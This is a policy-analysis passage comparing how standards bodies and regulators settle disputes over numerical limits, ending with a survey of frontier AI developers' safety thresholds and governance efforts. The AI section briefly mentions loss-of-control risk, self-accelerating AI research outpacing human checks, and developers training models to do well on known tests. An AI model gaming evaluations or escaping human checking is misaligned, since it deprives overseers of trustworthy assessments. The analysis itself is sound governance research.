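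A widely repeated estimate held that officials settled 85 to 90 percent of Council decisions. *Existing research on Council decision-making*, a chapter of Häge's doctoral thesis, notes that this figure came from a member of Coreper. It also describes a count by van Schendelen, who went through the agendas of every meeting of agriculture ministers in 1992 and 1993 and found that officials had already dealt with 65 percent of the items. This count can also mislead, because a file that ministers argued over at one meeting may return as an A-point at a later one.

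In Häge's data on legislative decisions, working parties settled less than 40 percent, and Olsen later put the share at 33 percent. These figures cover only the lowest level, so they contradict the older estimate less sharply than it might seem. In *Committee Decision Making in the Council*, Häge (2007) still concluded that officials at one level or another settle a majority of legal acts without ministers' direct involvement. His companion study, *The Division of Labour in Legislative Decision-Making*, found that ministers take part more often than the literature had assumed.

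Häge analysed 439 legislative proposals to find out why some are escalated. The Council's voting rule and the involvement of the European Parliament affected whether officials settled a proposal themselves. Officials tended to decide the more complex proposals and those that attracted less political attention. He found no effect of socialisation, the idea that officials who meet often come to think alike.

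He also found no effect from how far apart the governments' preferences were. This is surprising, since a bargaining model would predict that officials cannot settle the files with the widest disagreements. Preferences are difficult to measure, so a real effect could have gone undetected. Ministers may also take up important files whether or not their officials are stuck, in which case the number of files that reach them would be a poor measure of deadlock.

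### The suspension of an IEEE working group

The IEEE's 802.20 group began working on a standard for mobile broadband in December 2002. Like the ultra-wideband group, it became bitterly divided, but the main complaint was that one company had taken it over. According to Next TV's *802.20 Standards Work Group Halted at IEEE*, members from Intel and Motorola filed appeals alleging that consultants were voting as a bloc for Qualcomm. The group's chairman, Jerry Upton, acknowledged that he was a Qualcomm consultant. The complainants had commercial interests too. RF Globalnet's *IEEE-SA Suspends Activities Of 802.20 (WiMAX Alternative) Working Group* (2006) points out that the technology Qualcomm favoured could compete with WiMAX, which Intel and Samsung backed.

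Members could take their appeals up through the IEEE, and its Standards Board could also act on its own authority. On 5 May 2006, IEEE (2006) warned participants in the 802.20 group by letter that some of them had not fully disclosed whom they worked for, and that the group had become "dominated". The board suspended all the group's work on 8 June. Mills, who chaired the board, told participants in *Status of 802.20* (2006) that the suspension would last until 1 October. By August, four appeals were pending and the board was inviting evidence from participants (IEEE, *Invitation for submissions*, 2006).

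In September the board announced a reorganisation. It replaced all the officers to provide neutral leadership, according to Converge Digest. Government Technology's *IEEE-SA Adopts Plan to Move 802.20 Broadband Wireless Standard Forward* adds that the board set up new balloting committees and tightened the rules on disclosing affiliations. A new chair, Arnold Greenspan, took over in October, and the group could resume in November, five months after the suspension.

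The voting rule changed the following July, according to O'Reilly's *IEEE 802.20 Mobile-Fi*. Each organisation now had one vote, however many people it sent. The IEEE approved the group's standard in June 2008, but the standard never had much commercial success.

The board decided who would run the group and who could vote, but did not choose between the technologies. It could judge those questions without expertise in radio design. The 2007 change also dealt with a weakness of any rule that counts individual votes, since a company with enough money can send more people. The group finished its standard after the reorganisation, but a single case can't show whether it would have failed otherwise, or how much of the improvement came from each change.

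### Objections at the World Wide Web Consortium

At the W3C, someone who disagrees with a decision can register a formal objection. The staff then try to find a solution nobody objects to. If they failed, the consortium's Director used to decide or delegate the decision, as Seltzer, then a member of the staff, explained in an e-mail to members. Since 2023 the decision has belonged to a Council made up of staff and the members of two standing bodies, the Advisory Board and the Technical Architecture Group.

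The list of decisions that W3C publishes had ten entries by July 2026, not counting five experimental Councils that came first.

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Council overruled the objection | 5 |
| Council upheld the objection | 1 |
| Members adopted the staff's recommendation without a full Council | 3 |
| Members passed the decision to the chief executive | 1 |

The three cases in the third row used a "unanimous short circuit", in which everyone entitled to a seat on the Council must either accept the staff's recommendation or give up the seat. This saves the time of a full hearing when the answer seems clear.

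The successful objection concerned a plan to mark as obsolete the Vibration API, which lets a web page make a phone vibrate. In the most recent case, the objector complained that a draft on digital credentials relied on part of an ISO standard. W3C (2026) prefers references that anyone can read for free on the web, but the Council agreed with the staff that the reference should stay.

The record need not reflect a bias against objectors. Staff look for a compromise first, and objections with an obvious remedy probably never reach a decision, so the Council may see mostly those that are weaker or harder to resolve. Councils sometimes find a compromise themselves. W3C's *Council Report on the Formal Objections Against the Timed Text Working Charter* (2023) describes how one of the experimental Councils suggested a change to a working group's plans. Apple then withdrew its objection, but Mozilla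 considered the change insufficient and left the Council to rule on its objection.

The procedure can be slow. Le Hégaret (2025) announced on 13 May 2025 that the Council had overruled an objection to the consortium's privacy principles, eight months after he posted it.

Council members are also less neutral than the arbitrators in bargaining theory. The consortium's designers considered barring members with an interest in a dispute, but W3C (2023) explains that most definitions of an interested member seemed both too narrow and too broad. Excluding people would also have reduced the range of views on the Council and given members a reason to share their opinions privately to keep their seats. The consortium therefore accepted some bias so that the Council would know the subject and debate openly.

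### Executives who decide when consensus fails

Inside a company, someone usually has the authority to end a dispute. Kathleen Eisenhardt's *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989) examined how eight microcomputer firms made major decisions, such as whether to launch a product or form an alliance. The fast teams took less than four months, and the slow ones took at least six months and often more than a year.

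Eisenhardt found that the fast teams handled conflict by what she called "consensus with qualification". The executives discussed an issue and tried to agree. If they could not, the chief executive or the manager responsible for that area decided after hearing everyone's views. Slow teams tended to wait for a consensus that did not come, sometimes until an outside event forced them to choose. The fast teams also used more up-to-date information and considered more alternatives at the same time than the slow teams did, and their firms performed better.

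The responsible manager has reasons to compromise with other executives, although the theory of the chilling effect might suggest that the manager would refuse and wait to decide alone, as developer C could when the default was the threshold it wanted. The manager needs colleagues to carry out the decision, and someone else will be the responsible manager next time. Members of a standards body who compete with one another have weaker reasons to compromise.

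Eisenhardt studied eight firms in one fast-moving industry, which is a small basis for a general rule. She reconstructed the decisions largely from interviews, and people may remember a successful process as more orderly than it was. Good management may also have led to both quick decisions and strong performance, without one causing the other.

In *Want Collaboration?* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2005), Jeff Weiss and Jonathan Hughes recommend that companies require employees in a dispute between departments to go to their superiors together, with a shared account of the problem and the options. A manager who hears only one side, they argue, tends to adopt it and fight the other side's manager. People who have to write a joint account often find a solution while writing it. When they do not, the managers should settle the matter directly with each other and explain the result.

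Weiss and Hughes offer weaker evidence than Eisenhardt. They were consultants who drew on their experience and on examples from companies, and they did not compare firms that had the rule with similar firms that lacked it. The rule also relies on an employer who can order both sides to take part, and a body of independent firms has no such employer. A time limit after which the willing side could escalate alone would help such a body.

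### What a rarely used path means

The Army received 11 wetland disputes in about 32 years. That could mean the prospect of escalation leads the agencies to settle almost everything at lower levels. Or officials may give in because they find escalation too slow, too risky or too damaging to their relations with the other agency.

The running example shows how these explanations can produce the same count of zero escalations. If the developers expect a ruling of 35 and escalating takes 10 points from each, B prefers escalating to having no standard. If B can escalate alone, the others know it would, so all four accept a threshold between 25 and 45, and nobody escalates. If escalating takes 30 points instead, B would lose 35 by escalating, compared with 25 if there were no standard, and the others would lose more. Again nobody escalates, but A and D still cannot agree, so there is no standard.

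The wetland records contain some evidence for each explanation. Nine of the 20 cases ended after an EPA region had escalated to its headquarters but before headquarters escalated to the Army, which suggests that the next step was a credible threat. But in 2019 the EPA let a deadline pass without sending a letter about Alaska's proposed Pebble copper and gold mine. E&E News' *EPA punts on latest Pebble mine decision* reports that, according to its sources, Matthew Leopold, the agency's top lawyer, was uncomfortable with the draft's wording, and that the agency asked the Corps for more time. The Fish and Wildlife Service criticised the project at the same stage, so the missing letter did not mean that federal officials were satisfied with the project.

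Disputes that never reached senior officials would provide better evidence. EPA regions must send two warning letters before they can escalate. Counting those letters and matching them with the permits that followed would show how often the Corps changed its terms and how often the region gave up. Changes in how hard it is to escalate would also provide evidence. If a body made escalation easier and members then settled more disputes on their own, the threat of escalation probably led them to settle. If they instead sent up a backlog of old grievances, escalating had probably been too burdensome before.

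## How opposed parties have settled numerical safety limits

When a dispute is over a single number, each side knows which way the other wants to move it, and the gap between them is easy to measure. But such disputes have ended very differently. Bank regulators agreed on a number between their positions, a United Nations food body took a vote, and the board of an American electricity organisation overrode its members. Appliance makers negotiated limits on energy use, rather than safety, with the groups that wanted stricter rules.

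### The floor under banks' own models

A bank must hold capital in proportion to its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. Regulators publish standard formulas for this total, but many large banks are allowed to use their own models, which often give a lower total and so reduce the capital required. If a bank's models give a total below a set percentage of the standard one, called the "output floor", the bank must use the floor instead.

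Arnal and Lannoo (2026), in *Do Not Blame Basel*, use the example of a bank whose models give 76 while the standard formulas give 140. If it must hold capital worth 8 percent of the total, the floor works as follows:

| Floor | Total the bank must use | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 6.08 |
| 70% | 98 | 7.84 |
| 72.5% | 101.5 | 8.12 |
| 75% | 105 | 8.40 |

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international standards, had evidence that banks' models differed too much. For a study it published in 2013, 32 large banking groups assessed the same hypothetical loans. For 22 of them, differences in modelling moved a capital ratio of 10 percent by no more than one percentage point, but for the outliers the change was as much as two points. This was a reason to limit the models, but it did not show how tight the limit should be.

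The United States had long distrusted the models, while Europe and Japan insisted that they were often more accurate than the formulas. In late 2016 a member of the Bundesbank's executive board said that preventing any floor was a priority for Germany, according to Treasury & Risk's *Global Bank Regulators Stick to Their Guns* (2016). Small changes in the floor also mattered. GlobalCapital's *When does Basel III become Basel IV?* reports a Banque de France estimate that a 70 percent floor would constrain a quarter of international banks and a 75 percent floor half of them.

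The committee decides by consensus. It has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, and its standards bind a jurisdiction's banks only once it has put them into law, according to background information in a release by the Group of Central Bank Governors and Heads of Supervision, which oversees the committee. Business Standard reported that the members failed to agree in Chile in late 2016. The group had planned to approve the package in early January but postponed its meeting because the final numbers were not ready (BIS's *Finalising Basel III reforms* (2017)). The delay did not hurt the opponents of a floor, since there would be no floor without an agreement.

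The American side began to soften its position in May 2017, when Treasury & Risk's *U.S. Softens Basel Stance* (2017) reported that the Federal Reserve was ready to compromise on the level. The committee's secretary-general, William Coen, said the technical work was finished and "we just need to make a policy decision" (The Asian Banker's *Global deal on Basel bank capital rules*). But the talks were still deadlocked in June, according to BloombergQuint's *Global Bank-Capital Talks Falter as Germany Hardens Dissent* (2017). Once the dispute had narrowed to a range, the Europeans wanted 70 percent and the Americans 75 (Agence Europe's *Finalisation of Basel III regulations*). The central bank governors were due to discuss the dispute in Washington in October, with France the staunchest opponent (BusinessMirror's *Regulators seek Washington breakthrough in Basel talks*).

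On 7 December 2017 the governors and heads of supervision set the floor at 72.5 percent. Like ministers in the EU's Council, they had to agree among themselves. Euromoney noted that this was the exact middle of the expected range. But that range already reflected a large European concession. For the bank in the table, going from no floor to 70 percent requires 1.76 more in capital, while going from 70 to 75 requires only another 0.56. The Bundesbank's president, Jens Weidmann, said the result was hardly what Germany had hoped for (BaFin).

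Other terms made the number easier to accept. BIS's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* (2017) gives a starting date of 2022, a five-year phase-in, and a delay from 2019 to 2022 for separate rules on trading risk. *Basel heading for ‘rotten’ compromise, warns EU lawmaker*, an article from shortly before the deal, described an American commitment to the trading rules as essential to winning European consent to 72.5 percent.

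### What became of 72.5 percent

Covid-19 delayed the starting date to 2023. The EU began its own phase-in in 2025 at 50 percent, rising in steps to 72.5 percent in 2030. The 50 percent floor has no effect on the bank in the example, and the 55 percent floor for 2026 raises the bank's total only from 76 to 77. Some types of loan get easier treatment until 2032, and Arnal and Lannoo note that the EU could extend some of this relief to the end of 2036.

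In March 2026 American regulators proposed rules with no general floor. The Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to publish them for comment, as part of a package that its staff expected to lower capital requirements for the largest banks by 4.8 percent (ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026)). Arnal and Lannoo caution that much of the reduction comes from changes unrelated to the floor. They add that the proposal removes most internal models for credit and operational risk, so a floor would have little effect there. Under the 2017 agreement, a country that uses only the standard approaches counts as compliant. American banks would keep their models for trading, however, and in some cases the standard formula could cap their requirements instead of setting a floor. On 1 December, Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026) reported that the Federal Reserve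 expected to finalise its rules that month.

The EU is now reconsidering its commitment to the agreement. The Business Times' *Europe seeking ‘balance’ in review of capital rule ditched by US* reports that the European Commission promised in July to propose reforms to the floor by early 2027. The EU's financial services commissioner, Maria Luis Albuquerque, dismissed concerns that this would damage Europe's standing, saying that others were not implementing the agreement faithfully either.

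The agreement on trading rules has also broken down. The EU had already postponed its version to 2027. According to 24 Chasa's *ЕС отлага с три години новите капиталови изисквания за пазарен риск*, the Commission adopted a temporary regime in June 2026, to run until the end of 2029 unless the Parliament or member states object, citing delays in other major jurisdictions. *Basel rules risk fragmentation after key compromise* had compared the two sides to sprint cyclists who ride as slowly as possible because neither wants to lead.

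### A residue limit for ractopamine

Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle grow faster and leaner. The dispute was over how much of it could remain in meat. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a food-standards body run by two UN agencies, had draft limits of 10 micrograms per kilogram in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney, and independent experts had concluded that residues at those levels would not affect human health (3tres3's *UN food safety body sets limits on ractopamine*).

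Meat exporters such as the United States, Brazil and Canada wanted Codex to set limits for ractopamine in beef and pork, while the EU and China prohibited their own farmers from using the drug. Codex limits are voluntary, but the World Trade Organization treats them as a benchmark in food-safety disputes. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* explains that a limit would make it easier for exporters to challenge the bans. Countries with a ban were therefore better off with no standard than with any proposed limit.

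Codex tries to work by consensus but can vote by simple majority. It had no deadline for setting a ractopamine limit and no higher body to refer the dispute to. In July 2011, at a session attended by 136 countries, it again failed to reach consensus. USTR, the American trade office, complained that "political considerations should not cloud" the decisions of a food-safety body.

A year later the members voted, and the limits passed by 69 to 67 with seven abstentions, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*. One supporter switching sides would have produced a tie. Global Farmer Network's *Ractopamine maximum residue standards approved by Codex* reports that about 50 of the roughly 185 members voted for neither side, so a different turnout could also have changed the result. The years of argument had not changed the experts' number, and Codex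 adopted it once the supporters no longer needed the opponents' consent.

The vote did not end the bans. In October 2012 EU agriculture ministers deplored the new limits and stressed that the EU still prohibited both the use of growth promoters and imports of meat from treated animals (Agence Europe, *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine*, 2012). A country can accept a residue limit and still forbid its own farmers to use the drug, because Codex does not decide which drugs countries authorise. But an import ban keeps out even meat that meets the limit. The vote gave exporters an argument they could use in a trade dispute, but not yet access to the markets they wanted.

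### When electricity companies vote no

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for power plants and grids. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them and can order NERC to write or revise one. The clearest recent dispute was over EOP-012, a standard on preparing power plants for extreme cold. This dispute was less purely numerical than the other cases because FERC had asked for changes on several points.

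Power plant owners pay to prepare their plants for cold weather, but if they don't, other people can lose power. Large amounts of generating capacity failed during winter storms in 2021 and 2022.

A new NERC standard normally needs the support of two-thirds of an industry ballot. NERC (2010) told FERC that this rule could conflict with NERC's legal obligation to deliver standards that FERC had ordered. Slightly more than a third of the voters could stop such a standard from reaching NERC's board, and had already done so.

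Section 321 of NERC's rules lets the board have a new draft written, put it out for public comment and adopt it without the industry's approval. The board used this power in August 2024 for a performance standard covering equipment that connects to the grid through inverters, such as solar panels and batteries (NERC (2024)).

NERC's board used the power again for the cold-weather standard. FERC wanted the revision by 27 March 2025, but the latest draft had won only 44.54 percent of the vote, barely more than on the previous ballot. In January the board ordered a new draft with a 45-day comment period (NERC, 2025). RTO Insider's *NERC Board Approves Cold Weather Standard* reports that the board then sent the standard to FERC without ballot approval.

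The board had overridden the voters only months before, so they had reason to expect it would do so again. More than half still voted no. They may have thought the board's version would be no worse for them, or preferred to have someone else take responsibility for an unpopular rule. Some may simply have thought the draft was bad. The result is at least consistent with the chilling effect.

The board's power has since grown. A new Section 322 lets it order a standard that is essential to reliability if the ordinary process fails to produce one (JD Supra, *FERC Approves Potential Reduction of Stakeholder Input in Reliability Standard Development*).

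Once FERC approves a standard, companies must follow it regardless of how they voted, or face penalties. This makes compliance far more likely than with a Codex standard, though a legal duty does not guarantee that a plant will keep running in a freeze. NERC credits better preparation with preventing similar losses in more recent storms, but those storms came before the version that the board pushed through.

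### Washing machines and transformers

The US Department of Energy sets minimum efficiency levels for appliances. For clothes washers it uses two ratios, the weight of laundry washed per unit of energy and per gallon of water, so a higher minimum is stricter (Department of Energy, 2024).

Manufacturers generally want lower minimums and more time to redesign their products, while efficiency advocates want larger savings. But the two sides also share interests. The Appliance Standards Awareness Project's *Agreements* explains that industry wants to avoid a patchwork of state standards, and that both sides prefer the certainty of a deal to waiting for the department's decision.

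No committee can outvote any of the groups, because each group decides whether to sign the joint recommendation. The Department of Energy can then adopt the recommendation directly as a final rule. It also publishes the same text as an ordinary proposal, in case objections force it to withdraw the rule (Department of Energy, 2024).

A 2022 legal settlement committed the department to deadlines through 2024, according to S&P Global. Manufacturers therefore knew new rules were coming soon, with or without their agreement. In September 2023, their trade association and a coalition of efficiency groups, consumer groups and utilities sent the department joint recommendations (AHAM and ASAP (2023)). The deal covered refrigerators, wine chillers, washers, dryers, dishwashers and cooking products, so the parties could concede on one product in return for a concession on another.

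The department adopted the recommendations for washers and dryers and gave companies more than four years to comply, according to E&E News' *DOE offers compromise rules on washers and dryers*. When it did the same for refrigerators, the manufacturers' association praised the rule for allowing "sufficient time" (HVAC Insider). The washer rule dates from 2024 and manufacturers do not have to meet it until 2028 at the earliest, so nobody can judge compliance yet.

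Negotiations over distribution transformers, which reduce the voltage of electricity before it reaches homes, were less successful. In 2011 the department brought manufacturers, utilities and advocates together to negotiate new standards. They agreed on a standard for one class of transformer but not for the liquid-filled ones common on utility poles, so the department set that one itself.

When the department revised the transformer standards in 2024, utilities and manufacturers objected that its proposal could slow the shift to clean energy. The final rule required smaller savings than the proposal and allowed more time to comply, and advocates complained that it gave up much larger savings (Facilities Dive). Industry got these changes through the ordinary comment process, and a company that expects a similar result from that process has little reason to sign a joint agreement.

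### What moved the numbers

| Case | What ended the dispute | Who must act on the number | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output floor | Governors chose the midpoint, with concessions on timing | Each jurisdiction | EU phase-in with exceptions, no general floor in the US proposal |
| Ractopamine | A majority vote replaced consensus | Each country | EU kept its import ban |
| Cold-weather standard | The board overrode the ballot | Power companies, under federal law | Compulsory once FERC approves it |
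| Washers | A deal covering several products, with time to comply | Manufacturers, under federal law | Not yet in force |

Better information helped least with the final disagreement. Codex had an expert assessment for its limits, and the Basel Committee had a study of how much banks' models differed. Both helped define the problem, but neither got the two sides to agree on a number. The opponents objected mainly to how the number would affect their banks or import bans, and more research on risk could not change those effects.

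Trades on timing did more to settle limits. In the running example, A (at 20) and D (at 80) both refuse a threshold of 50, because each would lose 30 points, but only 25 with no standard. Suppose instead that a ten-year standard sets the threshold at 65 for the first five years and 35 for the last five. If A and D care equally about every year, each still loses 30 points on average.

But D may care most about the first five years, because it has models almost ready to release. If it gives those years three times as much weight as the later ones, its average loss falls to 22.5 points. If A gives the later years three times as much weight, because it expects more dangerous models by then, its average loss is also 22.5 points. B and C lose 20 and 15 if they weigh every year equally, so all four accept the phase-in.

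The drawback is that D gets the lenient years first. By the time the threshold is about to tighten, D has already had most of what it wanted from the deal and has a strong reason to ask for a delay. The output floor has followed this pattern in Europe, where the Commission promised to reform it while it was still at 55 percent.

At Codex and NERC, changing who decided ended the dispute fastest, but the effects were very different. NERC's board could send its text to a regulator with power over the companies that had voted against it, whereas the Codex majority had no power over countries that banned the drug. The Basel governors reached a compromise, but it still had to go through each jurisdiction's own rulemaking, where banks that disliked the floor could oppose it again.

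## Where AI developers agree and differ on safety thresholds

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly haven't agreed on what to measure, unlike the bank regulators who argued over 70 or 75 percent. Each developer publishes its own safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company looks for and what it will do if a model has them.

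A safety threshold in one of these frameworks has four parts: a hazard, a test, a level and a required response. The hazard might be help with making biological weapons, and the test might be a set of laboratory problems. The level is the test result that counts as dangerous. The response might be that the company can't release the model until it has filters that block harmful requests. The running example covers only the level, but the other parts matter too, since a company with a stricter level than another may still be less careful if its required response is weaker.

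### One hazard in five frameworks

Five large American developers all treat chemical and biological weapons as a hazard. The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and the frameworks that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published in 2025.

| Developer | Level | Main evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
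| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | A reasoned case, with no test score fixed in advance | Filters, access controls and security for the model |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices in creating a known threat | Tests and expert judgement | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release |
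| Google DeepMind | Enough help for attackers with low or medium resources to add severe expected harm | Early-warning tests, then a fuller assessment | Security, and a written safety case before release |
| Meta | Significant help towards a catastrophic scenario | Threat modelling and expert testing | No release until Meta has reduced the risk |
| xAI | The model answers at least one in 20 restricted questions | The measured answer rate | Better safeguards before release |

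Anthropic and OpenAI describe almost the same threshold, and both first consider what a model could do without safeguards. xAI's number measures how well the safeguards work, so a very capable model could meet xAI's limit by refusing nearly every restricted question.

Developers also compare models with different baselines. OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice with the help available from 2021 tools. Meta reserved its highest level, "critical", for a model that would uniquely enable an attack. If a rival had already released a model that gave the same help, Meta's model might no longer count as critical, but OpenAI's baseline would stay the same.

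Suppose each company had a model that could guide a biology graduate through making a known pathogen. Anthropic and OpenAI could release theirs behind filters, and xAI could release its model if it refused enough questions. Meta would hold its model back until the company had reduced the risk. Reducing the risk would be especially hard for an open model, because anyone can download its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and remove the filters. The companies could therefore all call such a model dangerous and still treat it differently, even under a joint standard if its wording was vague.

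Even a single company can recommend one response to a threshold and commit to another. Anthropic sets a higher threshold for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. It recommends that every developer whose models reach this threshold protect them roughly to "SL4", a security level from the research organisation RAND meant to withstand most operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic itself promises only to extend its existing protections to more uses and to share the most worrying threats with policymakers, because it says it cannot commit to the stricter recommendations alone.

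### Automated AI research

A model that can do the work of AI researchers could speed up the development of its successors so much that people could no longer check them properly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for this capability. Meta's and xAI's 2025 frameworks had none, though xAI's covered the broader risk of losing control of a model.

Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Google DeepMind has one level for a substantial but unquantified acceleration of progress, and another for a model that can do, at roughly the same cost as people, the work of any Google team focused on improving AI.

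OpenAI's highest level for self-improvement requires a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Because progress compounds, a fivefold speed-up has a much larger effect than a doubling. In Anthropic's illustration, better hardware and algorithms multiply a developer's effective computing power by 9 in an ordinary year. Fitting two years of such progress into one would multiply it by 81, and fitting in five years would multiply it by about 59,000.

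Anthropic's threshold is double the rate of progress in the fastest extended period before AI contributed much to the research, while OpenAI's is five times the 2024 rate. If progress was 1 unit a year in the first period and 1.5 in 2024, Anthropic's threshold would be 2 units a year and OpenAI's 7.5. A committee that compromised on a multiple between two and five would first have to choose a baseline, and that choice could matter as much as the multiple.

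OpenAI also has a lower level, "High", which a model reaches when it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, well short of replacing the researchers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains that "High" levels trigger responses, but that the 2025 version did not specify what safeguards a "Critical" model would need. OpenAI was supposed to halt further development until it had specified them. OpenAI therefore acts earlier with a milder response, and the other company acts later with a broader one, so neither can be called stricter overall.

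Tests may not be able to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed an earlier version of its AI research threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. That August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyberattack abilities in a new model. Both cases depended on how sure a company must be before it acts. Two developers with the same test and threshold can behave differently if one responds when danger is proven and the other when it cannot rule danger out.

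The wording of these thresholds also changes quickly. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that its doubling referred to progress in AI's abilities, not researchers' productivity, and revised its level for new weapons in May. Frequent revision makes sense while the science is still developing, but a committee that took two years to agree on a definition could easily adopt one that its members had already abandoned.

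### What developers have accepted together

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including all five in the table, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set thresholds at which the risks from a model would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The companies were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, though not all met that deadline. Many of these frameworks exist because of the commitments, but each company chose its own thresholds.

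AI developers have done technical work on comparing their safety thresholds through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum publishes reports on how to test models and write thresholds, and its members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. This work can help members use the same terms and learn from one another's tests, but it does not oblige any of them to change their thresholds.

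The European Union went furthest with its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code explains how developers can meet their existing duties under the AI Act. It is separate from the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, whose deadlines slipped. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs drafted the code after taking comments from more than a thousand participants. The Act required it by 2 May 2025, and the chairs finished it on 10 July, about ten weeks late.

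Independent experts drafted the code, so no developer could veto the text. Companies lobbied over it, but in the end they could only choose whether to sign. The Act's duties were due to apply on 2 August 2025, and if the code was not ready by then, the Commission could write common rules itself. A company that refused to sign would still have to show that it complied with the Act.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the Act. Fewer companies would probably have signed under a unanimity rule, since Meta would have blocked the text.

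The safety chapter names four risks that signatories must assess, including chemical and biological weapons and loss of control. Signatories must also define their own risk tiers and the conditions under which a risk is acceptable, and justify the tiers to the EU's AI Office. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices, still based on its own Preparedness Framework, fit the code and a similar California law. The code therefore lets the AI Office question a developer's thresholds but does not require all developers to use the same ones.

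### From a standards body to a White House accord

The US government made the first attempt at coordination in 2026, through voluntary testing. In June, President Trump ordered a scheme under which the government could examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In July, the head of Google DeepMind published a plan for a more permanent arrangement.

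Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes an American standards body with federal oversight and mostly industry funding. The proposed body is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would set threshold scores on a group of benchmarks, and any model that reached them would count as "Frontier-class".

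Such a score is used to decide which models need testing, not which are safe enough to release. Hassabis wanted developers to submit frontier models voluntarily at first, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to enter the American market, so the body would eventually need a pass mark. He suggested updating the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually keeping some secret from developers, who might otherwise train their models to do well on them. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

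By 15 September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exploring a body modelled on the same financial regulator, The Straits Times reported. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to start it without government oversight by the end of the year or in early 2027. They had provisionally named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

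Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order stalled for lack of support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, links the order's failure to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told the three companies to reach agreement within the industry before the government became more involved. Anyone who preferred no federal role therefore had a reason to hope the industry would not agree.

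SAFA's planned work includes supporting outside tests before release, setting rules for reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors. It would also spell out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have made. 李 adds that the planners had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does some testing, but some planners doubted it had the resources to test increasingly complex models.

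The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees it and approves its rules. As reported, SAFA would have neither compulsory membership nor such oversight, and Stan notes that nobody had set out its enforcement powers. The reports do not mention a voting rule either. One news aggregator claimed that SAFA formally launched in October, but this is unconfirmed, so it is best treated as a plan.

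Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, so the accord brought in two firms whose leaders had resisted new rules. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers:

- controls inside the company to monitor models, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers
- an internal team to check that the controls work
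- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board to oversee the rest

The accord contains no common test or auditor, though the companies promised to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Zuckerberg called the accord a start.

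A separate declaration in November, the Paris call for AI safety and security, had different signatories. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. They agreed to permit some independent testing and to develop and follow common technical standards. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed.

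On 30 November, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for further safety measures in two essays, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted Congress to require risk assessments and outside evaluators inside AI companies. He also wanted the government to be able to halt work on a model too powerful to contain easily, and companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest model to train later ones. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Both essays support restrictions on AI development, but Amodei's waiting period is a different rule from OpenAI's capability limit, which, as reported, included no test for whether a model had reached it.

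The accord was given deadlines three days later, when officials met the companies. CNA reports that each company was to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for implementing controls by 31 December 2026. The companies also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and said they would aim to have a board committee meet by then. These deadlines are short enough to produce visible activity, but a company can meet all of them without changing its thresholds.

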